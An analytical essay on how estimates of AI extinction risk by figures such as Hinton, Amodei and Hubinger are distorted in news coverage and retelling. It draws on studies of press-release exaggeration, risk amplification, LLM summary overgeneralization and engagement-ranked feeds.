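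PauseAI's later version of the list omits two qualifications from an earlier one. PauseAI had originally described Hinton's figure as the chance of extinction in the next 30 years "if unregulated", and noted that Christiano's risk rises to 50% "when you get to human-level AI". In the later version, PauseAI instead writes that Hinton recently called good outcomes for humanity "Kinda 50-50", which is a different event from extinction.

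News outlets have treated such lists as reference works. Windows Central reprinted one from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, and Scribner linked to PauseAI's to show how much the odds vary. Shendruk (2026) attacked the whole practice of giving such figures in the newsletter *Stop trusting the extinction math*, but also printed a table of five people's estimates and defined p(doom) as the probability of human extinction. The table includes Amodei, though in 2025 he spoke of things going "really, really badly".

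AI Impacts has a better list, which describes the event in each row and gives an end date for several of the estimates. It has two rows for the philosopher Toby Ord, both from 2020. He gave a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and a 20% chance that humanity would not survive in charge of its future if something more intelligent than humans appeared this century. The two estimates are consistent if Ord thought there was about a 50% chance of something that intelligent appearing this century.

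Wikipedia's list gives "10%" for Ord and ">10%" for Evan Hubinger, whom editors added in September. The estimates are further apart than they look, because Ord's covers a century and Hubinger's a decade. If Ord's risk were the same every year, it would be about 1% for the first ten years, so Hubinger's figure for that period is at least ten times as high. Ord's estimate is also for existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction.

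Even the worse lists are useful for showing that well-informed people have given answers from 0% to 99.999999%, a range that quoting a single expert would hide. They are least reliable for fine comparisons, such as whether Amodei is more worried than Elon Musk.

### Five figures and where they came from

| Speaker | Figure | Event | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2025 | 10–20% | AI systems take over | none | none |
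| Geoffrey Hinton, October 2026 | 10–20% | Human extinction | the coming decades | none |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | none | none |
| Elon Musk | about 20%, 10–20% or 10–30%, depending on the retelling | AI takes over or destroys humanity | none | none |
| Roman Yampolskiy, 2024 | 99.9% to 99.999999% | AI ends humanity | 100 years | someone builds the AI |
| Yann LeCun, 2026 | no number; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | doom, not defined | none | none |

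Hinton's estimate has stayed much the same, but the risk it describes has changed. In the 2025 interview reported by Fortune, he was talking about AI taking control, which people might survive. According to dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a report on a conference session, he put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20%. By October 2026 he was giving 10% to 20% for extinction. Treating these figures as a record of steady belief merges three different risks.

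Hinton also gave two different figures for existential risk in 2024. He said that he personally thought the risk was "more than 50 percent", a remark that *If Anyone Builds It* quotes. His other figure, 10% to 20%, was an "all-things-considered" estimate, the usual term for one that gives weight to the views of people who disagree. A campaigner and a skeptic could each quote Hinton correctly from that year and give figures that differ by a factor of three or more.

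Hinton claims little precision. He made his "wild guess" remark to CNN in August 2026, and Scribner quotes him as adding, "They're just giving you their gut feeling." A month later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's figure was based on neither science nor research. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reported Hinton's reply, which came as he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

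*辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange from 凤凰网, reports that Hinton said he isn't predicting anything and only wants people to know that something extremely serious could really happen. He compared the figure to a 10% chance that a car will roll over, and said nobody would get into that car. Huang and Hinton thus agree that the number is not a measurement. If its purpose is to warn people, rounding 15% to 10% or 20% hardly matters. Replacing a takeover with extinction still matters, because it changes what people think will happen to them.

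Others have described Amodei's estimate more dramatically than he has. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) reported that he saw a 10% to 25% chance that AI "could destroy humanity". Read literally, this is the chance of a possibility, but most readers probably skipped the "could". In 2026, Scribner described the same range as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome". Amodei's own phrase from 2025, "really, really badly", might include extinction, but also many outcomes that humanity would recover from. Axios quoted him exactly when it returned to the subject in September 2026.

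The estimate attributed to Musk varies by source. Axios reported that he has put the risk "as high as 20%", and Scribner reported that he put it "around 20%". Wikipedia listed 10–30% in March 2026 and has since changed it to 10–20%. Hinton said in 2025 that he was "in the unfortunate position" of agreeing with Musk on 10% to 20%, but he was talking about a takeover, while the headline that Wikipedia's editors cite for Musk is about AI destroying humanity.

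Rounding a probability near 100% can greatly change the chance of survival it implies. The estimate by Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, circulates as 99.9%, 99.99% and 99.999999%. All three look like "almost certain", but they give humanity a survival chance of one in a thousand, one in ten thousand and one in a hundred million, so the chance implied by the first is a hundred thousand times that of the last. Yampolskiy posted the longest version on X in March 2024 with a link to PauseAI's list of estimates, which suggests that he was stating his position on that scale more than reporting a calculation. Windows Central's *ChatGPT downplays AI's threat to humanity* put the longest version in its headline but mentioned only in the text his view that not building the AI would avert the outcome, so the headline alone reads as an unconditional prediction rather than a recommendation.

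LeCun, a founder of the field who now runs the company AMI Labs, is the person most quoted for reassurance about AI risk, and people have done much the same to his views. Wikipedia lists his estimate as less than 0.01%, with the note "Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". His 2026 remark was weaker: he said any guess was a wild one, and his comparison with nuclear war sets no particular limit. A reader who gives nuclear war a 5% chance could accept the comparison and still put doom at 1%, a hundred times Wikipedia's figure. In 2023, as Bove reported, he called it "utterly impossible" for AI to develop dangerous and uncontrollable abilities overnight. Quoting this as his view of AI risk in general would make him sound more certain than his later words do.

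### The September 2026 statements

The most widely repeated figure of 2026 began as a reply. On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His warning gave a timeframe, the end of the decade, but no probability.

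Hubinger answered on behalf of his colleagues as well as himself when he said, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He gave the probability only as his own estimate, saying he "personally" thought it was ">10% within the next decade".

Coverage began the next day with Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* and Scribner's explainer for Axios. The News International published *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) in Pakistan on September 10. On September 11, 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of a Chinese news site, published *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), based on a Business Insider report. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* appeared on September 13 and Shendruk's newsletter on September 16. Scripps News published Brown's (2026) *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* on September 17, and local television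 stations also ran it.

| Where | Chance | Horizon | Whose view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | more than 10% | next decade | Hubinger |
| Tom's Hardware, headline | more than 10% | next 10 years | an Anthropic safety researcher |
| Scribner, first sentence | "non-zero" | next decade | AI researchers |
| The News International, subheading | none | within 10 years | an Anthropic researcher, under a headline about Hinton |
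| 凤凰网科技, text | more than 10% | next 10 years | Coxon |
| Tom's Guide, headline | none | none | an ex-Anthropic researcher |
| Shendruk, text | "one in ten", then "greater than 10%" | by 2030 | Anthropic's head of alignment science |
| Brown, summary | none | "within the decade" | people in the AI industry |

Much of this reporting was accurate. The Tom's Hardware headline includes the limit, the event, the time horizon and the right kind of speaker, so all four can fit in one line. Fox Business included nearly as much. Axios's article on the spread of the debate also named Hubinger and kept "over 10%" and "within the next decade". Tom's Guide left the number out of its headline about Coxon, who had not given one.

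Even careful writers treated "more than 10%" as about 10% once they started to explain it. Under its accurate headline, Tom's Hardware joked that the chance was "just slightly less" than that of the New York Jets reaching the playoffs, which only works if the figure is about 10%. Axios discussed "a 10% p(doom)" and a one-in-ten chance of an aircraft disaster. Both changes made the danger sound slightly smaller than Hubinger's estimate did. Scribner's "non-zero chance" made it sound much smaller, because the phrase could also describe a one-in-a-billion chance.

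The accounts also reported different parts of the rest of Hubinger's comments. Tom's Hardware reported that he had reassured the public that Anthropic was "trying its best". Axios reported that he thought the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. The two reports don't contradict each other, but Hubinger would have seemed calmer to a reader who saw only the first.

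The time horizon changed most in Shendruk's newsletter. She quoted Hubinger's two sentences word for word, then a few lines later referred to a greater than 10% chance that AI would destroy humanity "by 2030". The date most likely came from Coxon's phrase "end of the decade", which other outlets had printed beside Hubinger's figure. Brown's "within the decade" is ambiguous because it can mean the next ten years or the years up to 2030.

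This shortens the period from ten years to a little over four. At a constant yearly risk, a 10% chance over ten years comes to only about 4% by the end of 2030, while a 10% chance by the end of 2030 comes to about 22% over the full decade. Hubinger was worried about systems that don't exist yet, so he may well see more of the danger in the later years, which would make his figure for 2030 even lower. Shendruk's main complaint, that these figures are hunches without data behind them, doesn't depend on the date, but she attributed a considerably higher estimate to Hubinger than the one he gave.

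Axios merged Hubinger's figure with older ones. It wrote that influential people had echoed his position for years, and listed Hinton's 10% to 20%, Musk's 20% and Amodei's 25%. The article was right that senior people had long taken the danger seriously, which was useful to readers who suspected a publicity stunt before Anthropic's stock market listing. But in the quotes Axios used, none of the three said anything about the next ten years, and Amodei didn't specify extinction. The comparison therefore hid what was new about Hubinger's claim, which was that it combined a narrowly defined event with a short time frame.

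News coverage also attributed the figure to the wrong person. On the Wednesday, the BBC program *Newsnight* asked Hinton about it. 凤凰网科技 reported that the presenter was astonished that Hinton largely agreed with Coxon, whom it called a top safety researcher and credited with the "more than 10%". Coxon had worked on pretraining. Hubinger was the safety researcher who gave the figure. The News International then put Hinton's name in the headline and an unnamed Anthropic researcher's ten-year warning directly below it, so a reader scrolling past would think the warning was Hinton's.

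Hinton had mainly added a shorter timeline. He used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it is perhaps ten or less. He said that 1% would be a silly answer for the probability and that 10% seemed a reasonable enough guess, but that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. The Chinese headline kept the 10%, with the claim that it was not scaremongering.

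## Where exaggeration enters between the paper and the reader

Some AI risk figures began to change before reporters saw them. Karanam, who helped run the UCL survey, gave a post about it a stronger title than the answers supported. Harris and Raskin dropped half of the outcome in the AI Impacts question before newspapers repeated their version. Finding out where such changes usually happen requires comparing many originals with their retellings. Researchers have done this mostly in health science, so most of the evidence in this section concerns food, drugs and laboratory animals.

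### How researchers measure exaggeration

Exaggeration is a retelling that claims more than its source supports. To count it, researchers need a rule that gives two people the same answer when they apply it to the same text. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) used the peer-reviewed paper as the baseline and counted a press release or news story as exaggerated if it went further than the paper in any of three ways.

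One kind of exaggeration was in the advice given to readers. A paper might give none, while the news story told readers to change what they eat. Another was in claims about cause and effect, which the team checked only in observational studies of people. They rated these claims on a seven-point scale, on which "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranks lower than "drinking wine might increase cancer risk", and "drinking wine increases cancer risk" ranks higher than both. The last was in applying animal findings to humans, as when a study of stress in pregnant rodents turns into a story about pregnant women.

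By this rule, an exaggerated story can still be true, because the paper may have been too cautious. A story that repeats an overblown paper's claims counts as accurate. Sumner and colleagues thought overblown papers were the more common problem, so they expected their rates of exaggeration to be too low.

*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) reports that readers don't consistently distinguish "might increase", "linked to" and "associated with", although the scale can count a move from one to another as exaggeration. The scale also detects only claims that get stronger, so a similar one for AI risk would miss headlines like IT Brew's, which made researchers sound less worried than they were.

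### What press releases pass on

Sumner and colleagues collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued about health research in 2011, along with the papers and 668 news stories. They found exaggeration in more than a third of the releases, and the news stories usually matched the releases.

| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated when the release did | News stories that exaggerated when the release did not |
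|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Combining these rates with the number of stories in each group shows roughly where the exaggeration started. About seven in ten of the stories that overstated cause and effect followed a release that had already done so. The share was about three in four for exaggerated advice and more than eight in ten for exaggerated claims from animal research. In the remaining stories, journalists added the exaggeration themselves or took it from a source other than the university's release.

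Scientists usually help to draft these press releases and approve them before they go out, so Sumner and colleagues assigned most of the responsibility for the exaggeration to scientists rather than press officers. Those scientists work under pressure from universities that compete for attention. Exaggeration didn't clearly lead to more news coverage, either. Of the releases that overstated cause and effect, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

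Bratton and colleagues repeated the study with press releases from 2014 and 2015, and the result for cause and effect held up almost exactly. News stories exaggerated 82% of the time when the release did and 16% of the time when it didn't. The result for animal research also held, at 72% and 9%. The result for advice did not hold. Stories exaggerated advice 49% of the time when the release did and 60% of the time when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suspected that the problem was their definition of exaggerated advice. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a responsible journalist might warn readers not to overindulge, and the coders would have to count that warning as exaggerated advice.

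Bratton and colleagues also describe a Dutch study whose findings on news coverage differed from those of the British studies. In the Dutch study, exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to make the news. Nobody knows whether the findings differ because of the country, the year or something else.

Figures about AI risk rarely start in a university press release. Hubinger's began as a post on X, and Christiano's in a podcast. But some other document often gives reporters a ready-made sentence to repeat, as the Center for Humane Technology's page did for the AI Impacts survey. The health studies suggest checking that sentence before blaming the newspaper. They don't measure how often such sentences are wrong about AI, and when a figure comes from a podcast, there is no peer-reviewed paper to check the coverage against, so the closest substitute is a transcript.

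### A trial of altered press releases

Exaggeration in the news might also match exaggeration in press releases because some findings are easy to overstate. A journalist who never read the release would then exaggerate in the same way as the press officer. Sumner and colleagues acknowledged that their data couldn't exclude this. Ruling it out requires an experiment that changes the wording of releases at random and checks whether the news changes too.

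Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran an experiment with nine British press offices, which sent in 312 press releases just before publication. The researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. In one group, they suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, such as "may increase" for an observational study. In another, they suggested a sentence explaining whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group got both suggestions, and the control group got only an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage". Press offices could refuse any suggested change. Two coders then rated the resulting 2,257 news stories without knowing which group each release had been in.

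Headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had tried to adjust the release's claims, and 52% of the time when they hadn't. That difference is small but statistically significant. For the main claims in the text, the figures were 62% and 60%, a difference that could be due to chance.

When the team instead sorted the releases by their published wording, the gaps were much bigger. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline did and 32% when it didn't. For main claims, the figures were 67% and 39%. But press offices, not chance, determined which group each release fell into, so this comparison shows only a correlation, as the 2014 study did.

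The randomized effect was small partly because the trial barely changed the releases. Many were already cautious before the researchers suggested anything, and press offices accepted only 60% of the suggestions for main claims and 41% of those for headlines. Among releases about observational studies, 91% had cautious main claims in the groups that got wording suggestions, compared with 82% in the others. If the wording of releases caused the full 28-percentage-point difference in news in the second comparison, this nine-point gap should have shifted the news by two or three points. The trial found a shift of two points, which is consistent with releases having a strong influence on news or none.

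The result for headlines is firmer, though nearly all of the improvement came from the group that got both suggestions. Its headlines matched the evidence 62% of the time, compared with 52% in the control group and 49% in the group with new wording alone. The trial adds randomized evidence that changing a press release can change a headline, but the size of the effect and the best change to make remain uncertain. It found no drop in coverage, with 55% of releases making the news whether or not the researchers had suggested more careful claims.

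The most useful result for AI may be that 20% of news stories included an explanatory sentence when the press release had one, but fewer than 1% did when it didn't. This is also a correlation, but it is hard to see how a reporter would learn about a limitation that the release never mentioned. Journalists are unlikely to add a condition such as "if someone builds human-level AI" when a researcher leaves it out, and many will probably drop it even when it is included.

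News coverage may be more likely to keep a time horizon than the caveats in the trial. Those caveats were long sentences, mostly separate from the claim, such as "this was an observational study, which does not allow us to conclude" that wine caused the cancer. "Within the next decade" is only four words and can fit inside the claim, which may be why several headlines about Hubinger's estimate kept it.

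Press offices can also improve without a trial. Under 10% of the participating offices' releases on observational studies in 2014 and 2015 included explicit warnings about cause and effect, compared with over 30% of the drafts they sent in for the trial. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found that overstated causal claims became less common after the 2014 study came out.

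### Passing a risk along a chain of people

After a news story appears, readers retell it to one another. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied this step with an experiment modeled on the game of telephone. Almost none of the participants had heard of its subject, triclosan, an antibacterial chemical with disputed side effects.

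The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles with conflicting views on the chemical triclosan. That person then discussed it with a second person, without access to the articles, for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to a third, and so on. There were 15 chains of between 7 and 12 people, and the researchers analyzed the first ten people in each. They identified 61 separate pieces of information in the transcripts and followed each one down the chains.

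Most of the information disappeared. In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the second conversation and three reached the end, all three distorted. People along the way added seven new ones. Losses were heaviest at the start, then settled at about 20% per retelling. At that rate, only a third of the remaining details would survive five more conversations. The chains also ended on different topics, one on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding.

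The overall tone survived better than the facts. The team marked each sentence as negative, positive or neutral about triclosan, and found that negative sentences outlasted positive ones. They also calculated the share of each kind that a person passed on. For example, if someone heard ten negative and ten positive statements and repeated eight negative and four positive ones, the shares would be 80% and 40%.

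On average, people kept more of the negative statements, but this depended on their own view. Those who considered the chemical dangerous tended to drop the reassuring statements, while those who were less concerned tended to do the opposite. The correlation was weak, at 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers measured these views after the conversations, so what people had just heard might have shaped their views.

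In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020) asked 141 people how concerned they were about triclosan before giving them articles to read, so that the reading could not affect their answers. Each person then wrote a message to inform someone else. People who had been more concerned at the start wrote more negative messages (a correlation of 0.29). Their prior views did shape the messages, but most of the variation between messages had other causes.

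Moussaïd and colleagues also estimated how far a message moves its listener. On a scale from 0 (not dangerous) to 1 (extremely dangerous), a person moved about 45% of the way from their starting view toward the tone of the message:

new view = old view + 0.45 × (tone of message − old view)

A message's tone is the share of its positive and negative statements that are negative. Someone who starts at 0.2 and hears a message that is 80% negative moves 45% of the way from 0.2 to 0.8, which is 0.47. That person then passes on a version influenced by the new view. When the researchers simulated long chains of like-minded people, a balanced message gradually changed until it matched the group's initial view, and alarmed groups became more alarmed while calm groups became calmer.

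Nuclear power is probably a closer match for AI catastrophe than a chemical in soap, because both raise the prospect of uncontrollable, involuntary mass death, which psychologists call a dread risk. *Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) compared seven chains of people passing on written messages about nuclear energy with seven about food additives. All the chains began with articles that balanced good and bad points. Across the nuclear chains, 74% of the evaluative statements were negative, compared with 65% for additives. Negativity rose significantly along the nuclear chains and not along the additive chains, but with so few chains, the difference between the two trends was not statistically significant.

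At the sixth position, each chain split in two. One person read the original articles along with the latest message, and the other read only the message. Reading the articles cut the share of distorted statements in the next message from 61% to 20%, but did not make it detectably less negative. If messages about AI risk change in the same way, a link to the original survey might correct the facts in a post without making it sound less alarming. However, people who already knew more about the topic passed on less negative messages.

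None of these chains included a probability, so we can't tell from them how fast "10% within a decade" turns into "10%". Online, people can also repost exact words or share a screenshot instead of retelling, so a percentage can spread unchanged through thousands of accounts. Details such as the time frame are lost when somebody writes a new sentence around the number. The bias toward bad news may not fully apply to AI risk figures either, since the traced ones changed in both directions.

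### Summaries by language models

A growing number of readers get summaries written by AI. Chatbot use for news had reached 10% of respondents in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Reeves (2026) noted in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. Most users may therefore see only the summary.

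*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts they summarized. It checked for three ways a summary can broaden a claim. A summary can drop a quantity, so that a result about certain patients becomes one about patients in general. It can change the past tense to the present, so that a treatment that "was effective" in a trial "is effective". It can also turn a finding into a recommendation.

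Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a claim of this broad kind. For most of the newer models, the share in the summaries was far higher:

| Who wrote the text | Plain request for a summary | Request that warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original researchers | 20% | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
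| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Most models exaggerated more when told not to introduce inaccuracies. Peters and Chin-Yee guess that the instruction backfires in the same way as telling a person not to think of a pink elephant. They suggest that models tend to exaggerate in general because the people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) raises another possibility, that language models overrate unquantified claims.

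Summaries by three of the models also contained broad claims much more often than summaries of the same articles in NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. But the Journal Watch summaries were written by experts for experts. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that a university press office might do worse, and the British studies give good reason to think so.

Utrecht University's announcement of this study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, is itself an example of exaggeration. It opened by saying that chatbots "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. In the paper, 73% is the result for one model, LLaMA 3.3, with one prompt, and it counts summaries that were broader than the original, whether or not they were wrong. The paper also overstates a number. It describes LLaMA's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a broad claim,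 but 39 is a ratio of odds. About four and a half times as many summaries as abstracts contained one (89 versus 20).

Dropping a quantity is the most common change and the most relevant to AI risk. It would turn "48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance" into "AI researchers expect catastrophe". A shift from "was" to "is" does little harm to a probability estimate. Peters and Chin-Yee tested papers in science and medicine, and didn't test whether models keep a forecast's time frame or the conditions it depends on.

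In another 2025 test, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, studied how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked the answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included cases where an assistant credited a claim to an outlet that hadn't made it. A Chinese news site made the same mistake when it credited Hubinger's figure to Coxon.

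The headline of The Sofia Globe's *Study: AI assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time* makes 45% sound like the rate of false answers. The article reports that 20% of answers had major problems with accuracy, and that many of the others in the 45% had poor or missing sources. Gemini raised the average, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants. The assistants were also improving. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported that 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems in an earlier BBC test, and 37% did by the time of the EBU test.

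These models are all out of date, and a brief search found no repeat of either test on 2026 models. Newer evidence is more encouraging, but it measures other things. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 models extracted information from cancer research papers about as well as experts did, and the larger models rarely invented anything. They were weaker at criticizing methods and spotting contradictions. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reported that chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

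Neither result shows whether a model keeps a qualification when it repeats a claim. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, comes closer. The charity's staff put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. Answers to many of the questions were reliable, but several models presented a rule that applies in only one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A model that made the same mistake with an AI forecast would give the estimated risk but leave out that the estimate assumes human-level AI.

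### AI risk in the news

Researchers have also studied news about AI, though mostly to find out what it covers. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) counts how often articles from different countries mention each type of AI risk and compares American outlets by political leaning. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) argues that earlier studies of AI news had hardly dealt with risks.

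Methods for studying large samples of articles are poorly suited to finding lost details. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), which reviews this research, explains that such studies usually have to rely on identifying topics or measuring how positive the language is. Neither method would distinguish "a 10% chance within a century, if someone builds AGI" from "a 10% chance", because both phrases are about risk and are equally gloomy.

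A search found no studies that measure how often AI news drops an estimate's time horizon or condition. The evidence therefore consists of individual cases where someone traced a figure back to its source, which prove that this happens but don't show how often. These cases aren't a representative sample, because people tend to trace a figure when it has spread widely or looks wrong, while an accurate paragraph in a local paper goes unnoticed.

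Researchers could fairly easily measure how often news stories change AI risk estimates by using the method Sumner and colleagues used. They could collect every story in a fixed set of outlets that quotes an estimate, find the original survey, post or transcript, and check which of the five parts of the estimate appear unchanged in the story. They would need to count changes that make the danger look smaller as well as larger, which the health studies did not do.

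## Why striking figures travel further

Even if every story were accurate, readers could still get the wrong idea of what researchers think, because some stories reach more people than others. How far a story spreads depends partly on attention incentives, which are the clicks, shares, donations, sales or influence that people gain by saying things that get noticed.

People can respond to such an incentive without lying. Roger Babson, an economic forecaster of the early 20th century, believed that Isaac Newton's ideas could predict the economy. According to *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), his method didn't work especially well, but he succeeded by heavily advertising his more successful forecasts. Even if every advertisement was true, someone who read only the advertisements would have overestimated how accurate his forecasts were.

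### Twenty accurate stories

Suppose twenty researchers each estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century, and a newspaper publishes one accurate story about each estimate. Readers share the stories with high estimates more often, so those stories get more views.

| Estimate | Researchers who gave it | Views per story | Total views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
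| 5% | 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 10% | 4 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 20% | 2 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 50% | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 1 | 9,000 | 9,000 |

The group's mean is 13% (260 divided by 20), and its median is 5%. To find the average estimate that readers meet, multiply each estimate by its total views, add up the results and divide by all 40,000 views:

(0 × 4,000 + 5 × 8,000 + 10 × 8,000 + 20 × 6,000 + 50 × 5,000 + 90 × 9,000) ÷ 40,000 = 32.5

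The average estimate readers see is therefore 32.5%, two and a half times the group's mean. Only four of the twenty researchers gave 20% or more, but their stories got half the views. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct in any of the twenty stories, because the distortion comes entirely from how many people saw each one.

Now suppose readers also like sharing stories about researchers who see no risk, and those stories get 9,000 views each too. The average falls to 18%, much closer to the group's 13%, but the picture readers get is arguably worse. The five researchers who said 0% or 90% now get 63% of the views, while the twelve who said 5% or 10% get 22%. A reader would conclude that the field is split into two camps, when most of its members hold moderate views.

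### Headline experiments and ranked feeds

The example assumes that extreme estimates get more views. The best evidence on what people click comes from Upworthy, a website that became popular in the early 2010s with headlines now known as clickbait. Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, obtained data from 22,743 Upworthy experiments and kept the 12,448 that varied the headline. These included 53,699 headlines, which visitors had seen over 205 million times.

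In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3% in relative terms. Visitors clicked on an average headline 1.39% of the time, so one more negative word would bring the rate to about 1.42%, or 32 extra clicks for every 100,000 times the headline appeared. A positive word lowered the rate by 1.0%. These effects are small for a single story, but they would give an editor who tests headlines every day a steady reason to prefer the gloomier one.

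The results for particular emotions are harder to apply to AI risk. Sad words raised the click rate, but fearful words lowered it, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The result for anger was inconclusive. Headlines about extinction are mostly frightening rather than sad, so the study isn't clear evidence that they would get more clicks. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may affect sharing, which is public, more than clicking, which is private.

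Longer headlines also got more clicks, so an editor who cuts "within the next decade" to save space may not gain any readers. But Upworthy's chatty headlines from 2013 to 2015 are a poor guide to a news site in 2026.

Social media platforms add another stage of selection by choosing which posts to show. Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared ways of choosing posts in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now X. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying or retweeting. Participants then rated all the tweets in random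 order, without knowing which feed they came from.

Tweets in the engagement feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger (a standard deviation measures how much the tweets typically differ from one another). For political tweets alone, the difference was 0.75. The engagement feed also had 0.24 standard deviations more hostility toward the other political side.

Users rated the algorithm's choices only slightly higher overall than the newest tweets, and rated its political choices lower. Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets each person said they wanted to see. It was less angry and hostile than the engagement feed, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility toward the reader's own side.

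The study covers ten tweets per feed at one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole. It can't show what happens when people learn which posts the algorithm favors and write more of them, though Milli and colleagues think this could make the long-run effect larger. Researchers could adjust their risk estimates in the same way. A researcher who is unsure whether to say 10% or 30% has a reason to say 30% after noticing that colleagues with higher estimates get invited back on podcasts more often.

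Robertson and colleagues counted emotional words, and Milli and colleagues compared whole feeds. Neither study tested numbers, forecasts or AI risk, so they don't show whether "50% chance of doom" gets more clicks or shares than "10% chance of doom". Another study of the Upworthy data, *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023), was designed to test emotion, length, readability and the use of articles and pronouns, but not numbers.

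The real figures only loosely support the twenty-researcher example. The best-known personal estimates, such as Hinton's and Amodei's, are higher than the median answer to most of the AI Impacts questions. This could be because people share higher estimates more often, but it could also be because each person had a different event in mind, or because people close to the technology have better information. Coxon's resignation post also spread widely, even though it gave no percentage.

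### What each party stands to gain

Different groups repeat AI risk figures, and each has something to gain and something to lose.

| Party | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Newsrooms | clicks and subscriptions | trust, if the story turns out to be wrong |
| Platforms | time that users spend on the site | users who dislike what they see |
| Safety campaigns | donations, members and politicians' attention | credibility, if a figure turns out to be inflated |
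| AI companies | a reputation for powerful technology | freedom from regulation, and nervous customers |
| Critics of the warnings | readers, and attention for the harms they care about | credibility, if the danger is real |

Publishing both sides of a dispute is a fair way to cover it, and it can also benefit a newsroom. In September 2026, the news site Zeteo ran a pair of essays, one by the AI researcher Nate Soares arguing that the threat was real and one by the technology critic Paris Marx arguing that it was overblown. In an editor's note above *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026), Zeteo invited readers to become paying subscribers, so running both essays was probably good for business.

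Milli and colleagues mention internal tests at Twitter in which the engagement-based feed kept people on the site longer than the chronological one. A platform that measures success by time spent will therefore keep showing people political posts they say they would rather not see.

Safety campaigns need the public to believe the danger is serious, so "half of AI researchers" is more useful to them than "a median of 5%". But they also need people to believe their next warning, so a reputation for exaggeration would hurt them more than it would hurt a commercial website.

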